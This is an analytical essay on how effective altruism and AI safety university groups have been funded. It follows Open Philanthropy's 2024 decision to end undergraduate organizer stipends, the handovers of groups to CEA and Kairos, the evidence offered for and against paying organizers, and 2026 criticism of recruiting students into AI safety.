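In the same week, a similar argument broke out over the EA Infrastructure Fund. On 2 August, *EA Funds organisational update* (calebp, 2023) announced that the fund would become more independent of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had covered the operating costs of EA Funds, the fund's parent organization, for the previous year, and the Infrastructure Fund's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy under Claire Zabel. One aim was to make people more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

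A longtime donor wrote in a comment on *EA Funds organisational update* that the fund looked like a "slush fund" for giving money to friends. The donor thought that most of its grants to university, city and national groups paid for work that volunteers would have done just as well, and that the university grants were particularly bad. In the donor's view, few things would put students off EA faster than hearing that the organizer was paid a lot and that the funder considered the payment about as good as saving three children from malaria. The donor later conceded that the general impression might be outdated or unfair to some of the funds.

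The fund had been generous to organizers. Shlegeris, one of its managers, had invited people running groups to ask for $20 to $50 an hour, including the employer's payroll tax, and told them to ask even if they were happy to volunteer. But by August 2023 the donor was mostly criticizing past grants, because a year earlier the fund had stopped accepting most applications from university groups and directed them to Open Philanthropy. *The EAIF is discontinuing most university group funding* attributes the change to a shortage of staff at the fund and to Open Philanthropy's ability to give the decisions more thought. It also reports that the fund had accepted just under 85% of university applications, against about 68% at Open Philanthropy, and acknowledges that if one funder made more of the decisions, its mistakes would affect more groups.

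Someone who didn't work for the Infrastructure Fund defended the grants. They argued that paying people to spend significant time organizing could do more good than giving the same money directly to charity, because the group might produce future donors or people to hire. They also doubted that grantmakers were funding their friends, since most student organizers were too young and unknown to know them.

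The first argument doesn't require a very large effect. If a $7,500 stipend leads one extra student to give away 10% of a $75,000 salary, the donations repay it in one year. But the student has to be one whom a volunteer organizer wouldn't have persuaded, and the donor denied that paid organizers would achieve more than volunteers. The donor believed that groups needed paid organizers only once they had about 100 members, and that no EA student group was that large.

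A representative of the fund replied that groups with paid organizers tended to be larger, more productive and better at producing people who did valuable work. The representative acknowledged that this might be because funders had chosen to pay the organizers of the best groups. They thought the damage to EA's reputation was real but not particularly large, and that people who do difficult and valuable work should be paid for it.

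When someone asked for examples of impressive volunteer groups, a commenter linked to Dave's post, even though Dave had been paid to organize. Waterloo's group would have been a closer match, but its organizer called it small and didn't say what its members went on to do.

EA Funds also asked what measurements would convince the donor that paid organizers were or weren't worth the money. Counting a group's alumni in important jobs wouldn't be enough, since funding may have gone to groups that were already better. Knowing what the organizers would have done unpaid would help more. A funder could ask them or run a randomized trial like the one rossaokod proposed in April 2022.

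## December 2024: why undergraduate stipends ended

Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications for undergraduate stipends at the end of 2024, about two and a half years after it began paying them. Rose (2024) announced this in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, posted on the EA Forum on 10 December, which left students three weeks to apply on the old terms. The decision covered every kind of group, so undergraduates running AI safety groups lost their pay along with those running EA groups.

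Rose called ending the stipends a difficult decision and thought they had provided real value. Organizers had told Open Philanthropy that the money helped them do more, but also that other students often disliked it.

### The new rules

Rose announced a second change at the same time. Open Philanthropy would stop funding EA groups and pass them back to CEA. AI safety groups received the vast majority of the programme's other money, and they stayed with Open Philanthropy until Kairos took over in July 2025. From January 2025, new applicants could get the following:

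| | EA groups | AI safety groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group expenses | From CEA | From Open Philanthropy |
| Undergraduate stipends | None | None |
| Graduate student stipends | None | From Open Philanthropy |
| Pay for full-time organizers who weren't students | From CEA, but with no open application | From Open Philanthropy |

Undergraduates who applied by 31 December could still get a stipend, generally until the end of the academic year. Open Philanthropy didn't expect to pay any of them past the summer of 2025.

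The original announcement ended stipends for part-time student organizers without distinguishing graduates from undergraduates. Rose corrected this on 21 January 2025, calling it an oversight. Graduate students could still apply for stipends to run non-EA groups, because paying them was less unusual and their time had better alternative uses on average. Their reference rate didn't change.

Open Philanthropy also lowered the top of the range it quoted for group expenses, from $40,000 a year to $10,000. This may not have been a funding cut, since its 2025 page added that some larger groups needed more.

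Rose gave mostly administrative reasons for handing over the EA groups. Funding student groups well takes a lot of work for the amount of money involved, and Open Philanthropy's team had other things to do. CEA already mentored EA organizers and ran retreats for them, so it knew much more about how their groups were doing. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies. Rose said this was indirectly connected to the handover and that Good Ventures was not withdrawing from EA student groups.

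None of this explains why undergraduates had to lose their stipends. Open Philanthropy kept supporting the AI safety groups and said its view of the value of student groups hadn't changed.

### What organizers told Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had surveyed organizers it funded. On average, they reported that stipends increased their motivation, effectiveness and the hours they worked, and some could not have organized without the money. Rose described the effect as substantive but "not enormous".

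The same surveys showed that other students often viewed the stipends mildly to moderately negatively, or that organizers avoided the subject because they expected that reaction. Organizers themselves had mixed views of the stipends. Open Philanthropy also noticed that student groups in other fields rarely paid undergraduates for part-time organizing.

Rose didn't say how many organizers answered, what the questions were or how large the effects were. The size matters a lot, because a funder pays for all of an organizer's hours but gains only the hours they wouldn't have worked unpaid. The announcement also didn't separate EA organizers from AI safety organizers, although Zabel had argued in 2022 that generous pay would look less strange in an AI safety group. If the AI safety organizers had reported less disapproval, Open Philanthropy might have had a reason to keep paying them.

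Even with those details, the organizers' answers would be weak evidence that stipends worked. People who receive money have a reason to tell the funder that it helps, particularly if they want the grant renewed. They also have to guess how much they would have done without it. Students often become more involved in a club during their second or third year, and a paid organizer might credit the stipend for an increase that would have happened anyway. A comparison with similar volunteers would have helped, but Rose didn't mention one.

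The unfavourable answers are more credible, because organizers gained nothing by telling their funder that the pay caused problems. But they were second-hand reports of what other students thought. Rose also combined organizers who had met disapproval with those who only feared it. The difference matters because stipends reduced recruitment if students were avoiding groups over the pay, whereas organizers who were just embarrassed might have explained the stipend and found that few people cared.

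### Why the pizza survived

Rose thought of the decision as "spending weirdness points wisely". The idea is that people tolerate only so much strangeness from someone, so it makes sense to save it for what matters most. An AI safety organizer already has to persuade other students that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that's easier without also having to defend a payment from a foundation.

To support this, Rose cited a 2022 post about free spending, written by Rosenfeld, who had since joined Open Philanthropy. Rose acknowledged that EA-related spending was far lower by December 2024 but thought some of the same dynamics still applied.

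But Rosenfeld's post supports a broader cut than the one Rose made. The conversations it described were about flights to conferences and weekends in an Airbnb, and Open Philanthropy continued to pay for retreats, food, and sometimes offices. Rose accepted that these were unusual at some universities too, but thought their costs and benefits looked better, though the announcement doesn't show the comparison.

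Food might do better than stipends partly because a free dinner goes to everyone who attends, whereas a stipend goes to the person doing the recruiting. People are unlikely to suspect an organizer of running a reading group for the free food. In fundraising experiments by Barasch, Berman and Small, personal gain made speakers less persuasive.

Stipends were also expensive compared with the rest of a group's spending. At 2024 rates, paying one American undergraduate for ten hours a week cost about as much as the entire typical group budget Gertler described in 2023. Stipends for three organizers could therefore cost about three times as much as everything else.

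Open Philanthropy also had to evaluate each person it paid, often with an interview and references, while a request for expenses mainly concerned the group's plans. Rose didn't give this work as a reason for ending stipends, but it may have been a factor, since workload was one reason for handing over the EA groups.

Retreats are harder to defend on these grounds. They cost more than food and may seem stranger to newcomers, and by 2023 some organizers doubted that they were good for people's judgement. A group that wanted to seem less weird, especially if it held its retreat in a luxurious house, could reasonably have dropped the retreat before its stipends.

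### Is it wasteful to look frugal?

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong, objected the same evening in a comment on Rose's announcement. He argued that choosing less cost-effective grants to look frugal wastes money. If a group achieves less without stipends, the funder has to spend more elsewhere to do the same amount of good.

Habryka also thought the decision would make organizers' lives harder. They could once say they received a stipend because it was cost-effective. Now they would have to say that paying them made sense on the principles the club taught, but that their funder had given in because people found it weird. He thought people respect consistency, so compromising on principles to protect a reputation usually makes it worse.

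Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, replied that this was circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed that ending stipends did less good overall. It evidently believed the opposite, after accounting for students' reactions. If those reactions mattered less than Open Philanthropy thought, it had made a mistake but hadn't compromised its principles.

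Stein-Perlman is right about this. A student group exists largely to attract people, so putting them off makes it less effective. A funder that ignored this would miscalculate cost-effectiveness.

Habryka responded that the same reasoning could justify an EA group misdescribing its principles whenever that led people to take better actions. He found stipends a particularly awkward case because the students Open Philanthropy feared alienating were the ones the club was supposed to teach about cost-effectiveness. He thought spending more in total to appear thrifty had at least "the hint of deception".

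That objection is less serious because Rose published Open Philanthropy's reasons. Few newcomers seem likely to ask why a club president isn't paid, since almost no club presidents are. The awkward conversation Habryka described is more likely with committed members who know about the old stipends. His argument also fits EA groups much better than AI safety groups, which don't claim to teach people how to spend money cost-effectively.

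Habryka's claim about waste depends on whether stipends were cost-effective. David T, a third commenter, pointed out that Rose hadn't shown that they were. Paid organizers may do more than volunteers, but not enough to justify the money, particularly at rates that were high for campus work. There was also no evidence that the alternative uses of the money were worse.

Habryka agreed that he was making an inference, which he based on conversations in which Open Philanthropy's staff had told him that university groups did substantially better than most of its other grants. But stipends can be a poor use of money even when the group as a whole is an excellent one. If most of the benefit comes from having any competent organizer and a place to meet, paying that organizer could add very little.

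A simple calculation shows what one would need to know. Suppose a stipend raises an organizer's hours by a fraction h, and other students' dislike of it reduces the share of potential members who join by a fraction s. If recruitment is proportional to both, the stipend increases the number of members only if

(1 + h)(1 − s) > 1, or s < h ÷ (1 + h)

| Increase in hours | Share of potential members the group can lose before the stipend stops helping |
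| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

A group whose organizers work 25% more could lose up to a fifth of its potential members and still achieve at least as much. "Mildly to moderately" negative opinions might not put off that many people, since plenty join clubs they find slightly odd, which favours Habryka's argument. But the extra hours probably achieve less than the first ones, because organizers do the most important work first. The people put off by the pay might also be especially valuable members, if they are more sceptical than average.

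The table leaves out the cost of the stipends. The more a funder values each member, the less that cost matters. At the values CEA used in 2021, it would hardly matter, and the only important question would be whether a stipend attracted more people than it repelled. Open Philanthropy hadn't changed its mind about the value of student groups, so it must have thought either that the stipends' net effect on the groups was small or negative, or that the money could do more elsewhere.

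Neither side had published numbers that could settle the dispute. Stein-Perlman's point about reputation and David T's doubts about the evidence still hold, and together they undermine Habryka's claim that the decision was plainly wasteful, though they don't show that it was correct.

Another commenter, JWS, said that Good Ventures and Lightcone were in a kind of "Cold War". According to JWS, Good Ventures seemed to have ended any funding for Lightcone, and Habryka considered Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy bad for the world overall. JWS didn't know anyone involved and warned that this account could be very inaccurate. Such a conflict might explain some of the tone of the exchange, but it doesn't affect whether Habryka's argument works.

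### Students who needed the money

A commenter called Jason proposed an exception for organizers with financial need, who would be paid no more per hour than students typically earned at their university. Of the proposals made, this one best fits Open Philanthropy's own evidence. Dave, the former Columbia president, had also suggested need-based pay in 2023, and McCurdy had answered that need was hard to track.

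Jason suggested some ways to track whether a student needed the money, at least in the US. A funder could ask whether the student received need-based financial aid, what the official estimate of their family's contribution to college costs was, or whether they were giving up a paid campus job to organize. None of these measures is perfect, but universities have already done most of the work for the first two.

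Jason worried most about who would get jobs later. Organizing a group looks good to employers in the EA movement, where competition for jobs is fierce. If only students with family money can afford to organize, the movement will overlook some of the best candidates.

Rose's correction in January makes the lack of an exception harder to justify. One reason for continuing to pay graduate students was that they had more valuable ways to use their time. The same is true of an undergraduate who would otherwise work in a shop, compared with one whose parents pay the rent.

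Weronika, the only organizer of an EA group, described this situation in a comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism's companion post, published the same day as Rose's announcement. Weronika had expected to need a job to cover living costs, which would have left no time for the group. Weronika called a grant from Open Philanthropy "the single most important thing" that made it possible to set up the group and focus on it, and feared that some groups would now close and that only well-off students would be able to lead the others.

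Another commenter guessed that few organizers had applied mainly out of financial difficulty, and that most wanted an incentive to organize for 8 to 20 hours a week, which the commenter considered a perfectly good reason. A third commenter replied that paid work is normal for students who aren't in special difficulty, citing a survey of 10,000 British students in which 56% of full-time undergraduates had jobs, working an average of 14.5 hours a week. About three-quarters of those with jobs said they worked to meet living costs.

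We can't tell from these figures how many organizers needed their stipends. Students who volunteer to run groups may be richer than average, as Dave suspected. But a need-based scheme doesn't require many people to qualify, and it would cost little if few did.

The third commenter also pointed out that undergraduates commonly serve on club committees without pay, but that they put in perhaps two to five hours a week and share the work. A group that had relied on one person for 15 hours a week could therefore respond to the end of stipends by recruiting four people for four hours each. Finding them is difficult for a new group, which may have only one student who cares enough to start it.

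Need-based pay would probably also cause less disapproval. An organizer could easily tell a classmate "I get the same as I'd earn in the library", even if that meant revealing that they needed the money. Jason thought this explanation would be less convincing for organizers working fewer than about eight to ten hours a week, because campus jobs rarely have such short hours. CEA said it was tracking the concern about diversity and would consider organizers like Weronika, but in December 2024 it still didn't know how many there were.

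### CEA takes the EA groups back

CEA didn't replace the stipends. It thought pay for part-time organizers could be valuable, especially alongside mentoring, but it recognized the problems Rose had described and lacked the staff to set up a scheme. It promised to investigate and hoped to publish more by summer 2025.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had tried paying students on a smaller scale, offering organizers of newer groups $1,500 a semester for five to seven hours a week. Over a 15-week semester, that is about $14 to $20 an hour, closer to what Jason had in mind than Open Philanthropy's rates. By autumn 2026, CEA's mentoring no longer came with pay. Its *Organizer Support Program (OSP)* calls running a group one of the "highest-leverage volunteer roles" and invites anyone who finds it hard to apply without a stipend to get in touch.

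In summer 2024, CEA had taken over funding for the only two full-time organizers at EA university groups. Anyone else who wanted such a job had to contact CEA directly.

Group expenses moved over more smoothly, but with tighter rules. Open Philanthropy had let groups spend their grants flexibly, whereas CEA set amounts for particular items. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Group Support Grants*, a group in San Francisco can claim:

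- up to $6 a person for snacks at an event;
- up to $20 a person for a meal, but normally only once or twice a semester;
- up to $150 a person for a two-night retreat, if CEA agrees to fund one.

Groups in cheaper places get less money, and no group can spend it on stipends or co-working space. These limits would rule out the weekly dinners that the AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT serve at their reading groups.

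CEA also cut its default grants for the smallest groups. *Group Support Funding*, an earlier version of the rules that includes updates from September 2023, set them at $2,500 to $4,500 a year. CEA now offers the smallest groups $400 to $1,500 and a new middle category $1,500 to $4,500. The default maximum for larger groups is still $9,000, and groups can ask for more if they justify it.

Rose had written that other funders might see stipends differently, but EA organizers who wanted one now had to ask CEA, which relied heavily on Open Philanthropy, the funder that had just ended stipends. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for Effective Altruism — Groups Team Support (EVF, 2024)* (2024), Open Philanthropy recommended £240,000 (about $322,536) for CEA's groups team three months before the handover was announced.

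### What happened after the pay stopped

There are no published figures for organizers' hours before and after the change. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) has the closest data, which are counts for EA groups. CEA gives intensive support to EA groups at a few "pilot" universities and lighter support to many others.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Groups with lighter support** | | | |
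| People at introductory events | about 1,000 | about 1,500 | +50% |
| People who finished an introductory course | about 650 | about 700 | +8% |
| Highly engaged members | about 200 | about 275 | +38% |
| **Groups at pilot universities** | | | |
| People at introductory events | 205 | 638 | +211% |
| People who finished an introductory course | 113 | 235 | +108% |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | +133% |

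The changes are calculated from the counts. Li and colleagues reported much larger increases for three rows, apparently because they gave the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2024 count.

All six counts rose, so the end of stipends didn't cause a general collapse among the EA groups that CEA supported. But it could still have caused a moderate loss. Many stipends lasted until the end of the academic year, so some organizers were still paid during the first half of 2025. CEA was also supporting more groups, so the number of course graduates per group may have fallen in the lighter programme, where the total rose by only 8%. CEA didn't publish how many of the groups had lost a stipend, and some had probably never had one.

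Growth at the pilot universities is even harder to interpret because the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was trying to revive several of their groups, including Stanford's. *Updates on CEA's Pilot University Program* sets the goal of having strong succession plans at seven or more of the ten universities. The growth suggests that intensive support can outweigh the loss of stipends, or that few of these groups had depended on them.

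Other changes would have lowered the numbers. The CEA Groups Team and Jemima (2025) warned in *Important announcement for groups* that CEA couldn't pay out grants in June and July 2025, while it was becoming an independent charity. Payments resumed on 11 August, which was awkward for groups in countries such as Australia and Brazil, where a semester starts around then. CEA also moved much of its groups team onto a plan to grow the whole movement. McCurdy (2026) admits in *Growing requires growth* that "the Groups team suffered" as a result.

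Some EA groups at top universities were weak after the stipends ended. The Network for EA Support & Training, a newer organization that funds and mentors EA organizers, found that many had only one to three committed members, who didn't find their groups especially rewarding. Its founders wanted at least one full-time organizer at every university on their list and offered groups up to $20,000 for expenses. They thought being frugal meant promoting EA "with one hand behind its back" while consulting firms threw cocktail parties. But the network didn't compare these groups with the same groups in the stipend years, so their weakness could have causes other than the end of stipends, including FTX and students' growing preference for AI safety.

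Deci's puzzle experiment raised the possibility that people who lose their pay do less than if they had never been paid. Any such effect on student groups should be temporary, because most undergraduates who had stipends in 2024 will graduate within a few years, and their successors will never have expected to be paid.

There is even less evidence about AI safety groups. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which looks for students willing to start groups, found them at only 37 of the top 100 American universities in 2026. Its organizers thought one of the two main deterrents was the "huge time commitment", since the best-suited students were often busy with other ambitious projects. Their solution was to lend new groups some of their own time, or that of volunteers from other universities. A stipend might have helped a founder who would otherwise need a job, but probably not one busy with research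 or a start-up.

A better test would compare undergraduate organizers of AI safety groups, who lost their stipends, with graduate students, who could still get them. If undergraduates' hours fell after summer 2025 and graduate students' hours didn't, the loss of pay would be a likely cause, because a change in students' interest in AI should have affected both groups. Open Philanthropy already asked applicants how many hours a week they planned to work, so the comparison would only have required asking again a year later and including the undergraduates who no longer had a reason to apply.

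## 2025 to 2026: Kairos takes over the funding

On 22 July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for student groups and handed responsibility for funding most AI safety groups to Kairos, which was about a year old. The last undergraduate stipends were running out that summer, so Kairos mostly took over paying group expenses, plus the stipends still open to graduate students.

Open Philanthropy gave much the same reasons for the handover as it had for passing EA groups to CEA. It preferred to move small grants elsewhere when it could, but until then it had seen no clear candidate to take on the AI safety groups. It also thought organizers did better with more active support than it had been giving them. Kairos already ran a mentorship scheme for AI safety organizers, started by CEA's groups team. By Kairos's count, the scheme had supported organizers at over 35 universities.

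Kairos wanted to offer money and advice together. Covarrubias and Topaz thought a small organization could respond to organizers' needs more flexibly than Open Philanthropy. They planned to keep funding levels and the standard for applicants broadly similar, but groups would receive the money quite differently.

### How a group gets its money

A student who wants support usually applies to the Pathfinder Fellowship. In the autumn 2026 round, the application took about an hour and included recorded answers to two short questions, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* Each organizer had to apply separately, and Kairos made most decisions without a call. Applications closed on 28 July and decisions were due six days later, on 3 August, whereas Open Philanthropy had aimed to answer within six weeks.

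Applicants must be leading an AI safety group or planning to start one, and must know enough to explain the main risks to a beginner. Topaz also lists groups focused on AI policy, security and welfare as eligible.

Kairos then pairs each fellow with a mentor who has typically run a group for at least a year. According to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*, they have an hour-long call each week for three weeks and talk less often after that. Some mentors take on four or more fellows, and Kairos' *Apply to be a mentor for Pathfinder* calls these senior mentors a major part of the programme's value.

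Each group gets $500 to start with, which is enough for a few weeks of pizza and a little less than the median Harvard club received in either funding round of 2022–23. The fellow drafts a budget with the mentor's help, and Kairos uses that budget to decide on longer-term funding.

Most groups never receive this money directly. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity, acts as their fiscal sponsor, which means it holds and spends money for groups that have no legal entity. Organizers pay with a card that has a spending cap. Groups with a legal entity get ordinary grants.

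Before the cards, an organizer could have a year's worth of the group's food money in a personal bank account and have to explain it to the tax authorities. Covarrubias and Topaz expected the cards to simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track. A spending cap also limits how much money is at risk if an organizer loses interest early in the school year.

None of this ensures that a group spends its money well. A card statement will show that a retreat cost $3,000, but not whether the retreat was a good idea. The mentor has probably run a few retreats and can help judge that, although a mentor who came up through the same network may see weekly dinners and weekends away as normal.

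Experienced organizers can skip the mentoring and apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant at any time of year. Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* asked for a budget covering only the spring 2026 semester, so a group would have to justify its plans again before the autumn. Kairos promised to process applications by 2 February if they arrived by 23 November. That could be too late for a group that needed money for a January club fair, though applicants could say when they needed it.

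### Who still gets paid

Only graduate students can apply for a stipend from Kairos' Pathfinder Fellowship. Kairos stated this rule in *Pathfinder Fellowship* in autumn 2025, and *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) repeated it the following July. CEA's support for organizers of EA groups didn't include stipends, so neither of the main organizations funding student groups had gone back to paying undergraduates.

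Even graduate students may find it hard to qualify. The support grant form asks how many of a group's graduate organizers will spend at least 15 hours a week on it, excluding research. If that is the threshold for a stipend, it is demanding, since most of Open Philanthropy's grants were for 15 hours or less. A PhD student who spends two working days a week on a club may also have to justify that time to their supervisor.

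In July 2025 Kairos hadn't decided how to pay the stipends. BERI might hire the recipients as employees or contractors, both of which Open Philanthropy had avoided.

Ending undergraduate pay removed the awkwardness of a club president receiving a foundation stipend, but it didn't solve Weronika's problem. Kairos asks applicants how many hours a week they can give their group, and a student who works in the campus library will often have to give a lower number than one whose parents pay the rent. Kairos hasn't said how much weight it gives the answer.

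### How big Pathfinder has become

The autumn 2025 round had 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries, according to Kairos. With an average of about 1.3 fellows per university, most groups had only one organizer in the programme. Kairos probably funded more groups than these, because experienced groups could get support grants instead.

Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. The figure of 15 is from before the merger, when the programme offered mentorship but not the main funding for groups, so some of the growth came from Open Philanthropy's grantees moving to Pathfinder.

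Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced its $50 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and it aimed to have 18 by the end of the year. The grant averages $25 million a year, about eight times what Open Philanthropy's organizer fellowship had spent annually. But the grant also has to pay for workshops, an incubator for new organizations, a database of promising people and SPAR, which expected well over 500 participants in its next round. Kairos did not include a breakdown of the spending in its announcement.

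Student groups could be quite a small part of the total. A hundred groups with the typical $7,500 budget that Gertler described would cost $750,000 a year, or 3% of the annual average. Paying 100 undergraduates $15 an hour for ten hours a week, over a 30-week year, would cost

100 × $15 × 10 × 30 = $450,000

which is under 2%. Kairos could easily afford this, so a shortage of money can't be the main reason that undergraduates organize for free.

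Kairos is spending more on professional staff instead. It advertised for a head of groups, with a base salary of $140,000 to $195,000, or up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and for a generalist to work under them. It also plans to fund regional organizers, who would each serve several groups. Their closest equivalent is CEA's old Campus Specialist role, but a specialist was supposed to build up one university. A regional organizer could keep several groups running when their leaders graduate, but would have much less time for each.

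### One organization with many roles

Organizers now go to Kairos for money and mentoring, and may also want a place in its research programme or workshops. Kairos can also help with jobs. It asks support grant applicants whether it may share their data with organizations that are recruiting, and promises that refusing won't affect their application. It is also building Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants, who will be able to see their profiles or opt out.

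This is a clear improvement on the practice Hawking described in 2022, when organizers recorded private conversations without asking. But a student who wants to criticize Kairos now has more to consider than a grant renewal. There is no evidence that Kairos has punished a critic.

The handover also hasn't produced a second opinion on which groups should get money. In its announcement, Kairos thanked Asya Bergal, who had explained the old stipends in 2022, and her team at Coefficient Giving for "substantially shaping" its new strategy. A group that Kairos rejects can apply to Coefficient Giving's general call for projects, but that money comes from the same source.

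### The survey behind the funding

The main statistic in favour of student groups now comes from a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to do so. They included staff at AI companies and research organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their career paths.

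Of the 329 respondents, 82 (25%) named a university group. Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named EA conferences. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organization that Bergal's team was funding.

This is decent evidence that student groups have mattered to people in the field. A quarter is a lot for an open question that people could answer with "my partner" or "inherent curiosity". The survey also had more respondents than the 2020 one.

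But the funder was evaluating its own grants, and the survey has the same main weaknesses as the earlier one. It missed people whom groups had put off, and it can't show what respondents would have done otherwise. One person Bergal quotes in support of this kind of work would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but credits a grant and a fellowship with getting them there much faster.

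The choice of question matters too. The 25% comes from an unprompted question, the kind on which groups had also done best in 2020.

The 2023 figure also doesn't separate EA groups from AI safety groups. AI safety groups were still few and mostly new, so most of the 82 people were probably crediting EA groups. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders* (Chin and Rodskog, 2026) cites the result as a reason to start more AI safety groups. The result may well apply to them too, but the survey can't show that, and it gives no information about whether the organizers needed to be paid.

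Bergal's stories are more direct evidence about AI safety groups, though Bergal picked people who seemed to be doing valuable work. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, made most of his close friends there and met Buck Shlegeris at one of its retreats. Kaufman now works at Redwood Research, the AI safety organization Shlegeris runs. The reading group and the retreat seem to have changed his career.

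Kairos used an AI agent, with staff checking the results, to identify around 80 people who got full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after taking part in its programmes. The count covers all of Kairos's programmes, so it may include many SPAR researchers who never ran a group. Kairos thinks it deserves much of the credit, partly because many of the 80 had taken part only in its own programmes. They could still have found another route to these jobs without Kairos.

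Kairos now also believes that its most promising participants start doing useful work within five to nine months, down from an earlier estimate of one to three years. If so, student groups could be worth funding even if AI transforms the world very soon, which would answer a doubt that CEA acknowledged in 2021. But Kairos was only about two years old, so its successes couldn't yet include anyone who will need three years to get a job in AI safety, and this makes the typical time look shorter than it is.

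### Looking for founders

Most of the newer efforts try to find or train organizers without paying them. In July 2026 Chin and Rodskog launched the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, with funding from Kairos, to look for students who could start groups. They search social media and online communities and ask for referrals. After a short call, they help the most promising students find co-founders, plan a group and apply to Pathfinder.

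Their priority list has 36 American universities and colleges, including large state universities such as Ohio State and Texas A&M. This partly addresses the old complaint that funders cared only about a few elite campuses.

The initiative launched 12 days before Pathfinder's deadline, so it had little time to find founders for that autumn. Chin and Rodskog also assess candidates' availability, which raises the same problem as Kairos's question about hours.

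CEA's pilot for EA groups covers ten universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. It started in July 2024 with 15 organizers. By 2026–27, CEA wants each group to produce at least eight new highly engaged people a year and have at least 50 students finish an introductory course.

If all ten groups were still in the pilot in 2025, they averaged about 8 highly engaged members and 24 course graduates each that year. That roughly meets the first target, if CEA counted members in the same way, but is less than half of the second. A few strong groups could have raised these averages while several others did poorly.

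### Other money on and around campus

Paid staff at local hubs, such as the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative in Massachusetts and Meridian in the UK, also support some AI safety groups. People who want to do this work professionally can train off campus through MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety that added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. The fellowship pays $5,000 a month for ten weeks and covers housing, meals and travel.

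Philanthropies also give some money to universities to manage, as with the 2019 grant to Stanford. In December 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $885,000 over two years to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research and field-building under Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Texas at Austin*.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expects donors connected with Anthropic to make much more money available for AI safety soon, and sees this as a reason to train people now so that there will be good projects to fund. These donors might also give student groups a source of funding that doesn't depend on Moskovitz and Tuna, though they would have their own interest in what students think about AI companies.

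### What critics said in 2026

Critics in 2026 worried more about what the students would go on to do than about pizza and stipends. One asked how Kairos would stop the people it trained from helping AI companies move faster. The critic also asked whether, if there are nine researchers making AI more capable for every one making it safer, training equal numbers of both would slow AI progress or speed it up.

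A commenter on Bergal's post had offered a partial answer, with made-up numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 of each. The ratio falls from 10:1 to

10,500 ÷ 1,500 = 7

But the ratio improves whenever the newcomers are more safety-minded than the existing field, which is a very low standard. There are still 500 more people making AI more capable. Whether the world is safer depends on how much each kind of researcher affects safety, which nobody has measured.

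A commenter from MATS reported that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities, and guessed that one new safety researcher could offset as many as 100 capabilities researchers. If that guess is even roughly right, the programme looks very good. Student group alumni need to be counted separately, because a first-year who joins a reading group has usually committed to much less than a MATS fellow.

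Even a careful count would involve awkward decisions. Bergal gives Gabe, who led the Harvard AI Safety Team and then joined OpenAI, as one example of someone doing valuable work. But someone who thinks OpenAI makes the world more dangerous might consider that move harmful.

Another commenter suggested that recruiting people to work on AI risk had helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had therefore probably done more harm than good. Habryka replied that anyone who blames the recruiters for the companies must also credit them with a community that has spent years thinking about the risks. Bergal broadly agreed, and added that AI now attracts so much other money and talent that student recruits will hardly speed up its development. That seems fair about future recruiting, but it doesn't settle whether past recruiting did more harm than good.

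Habryka complained that some of this work is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. He roughly distinguished programmes that help people understand AI from those that funnel them into places with incentives to build more powerful systems, though a student group can easily do both in the same semester.

One commenter also complained of having met dozens of people who seemed pushed towards AI regardless of their skills or interests, including people with experience in public health and other worthwhile work. Another replied that talented people often stay out of AI safety because they underestimate themselves, and that Kairos had tried to word its decision emails to avoid both problems.

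Undergraduates may find that balance especially hard to strike. Kairos reports that more people are making "highly risky" moves into AI safety, such as dropping out of university. It treats these moves as part of the reason its participants now become useful so quickly. A student who leaves without a degree and whose AI safety career doesn't work out could lose far more than they gained from a stipend.
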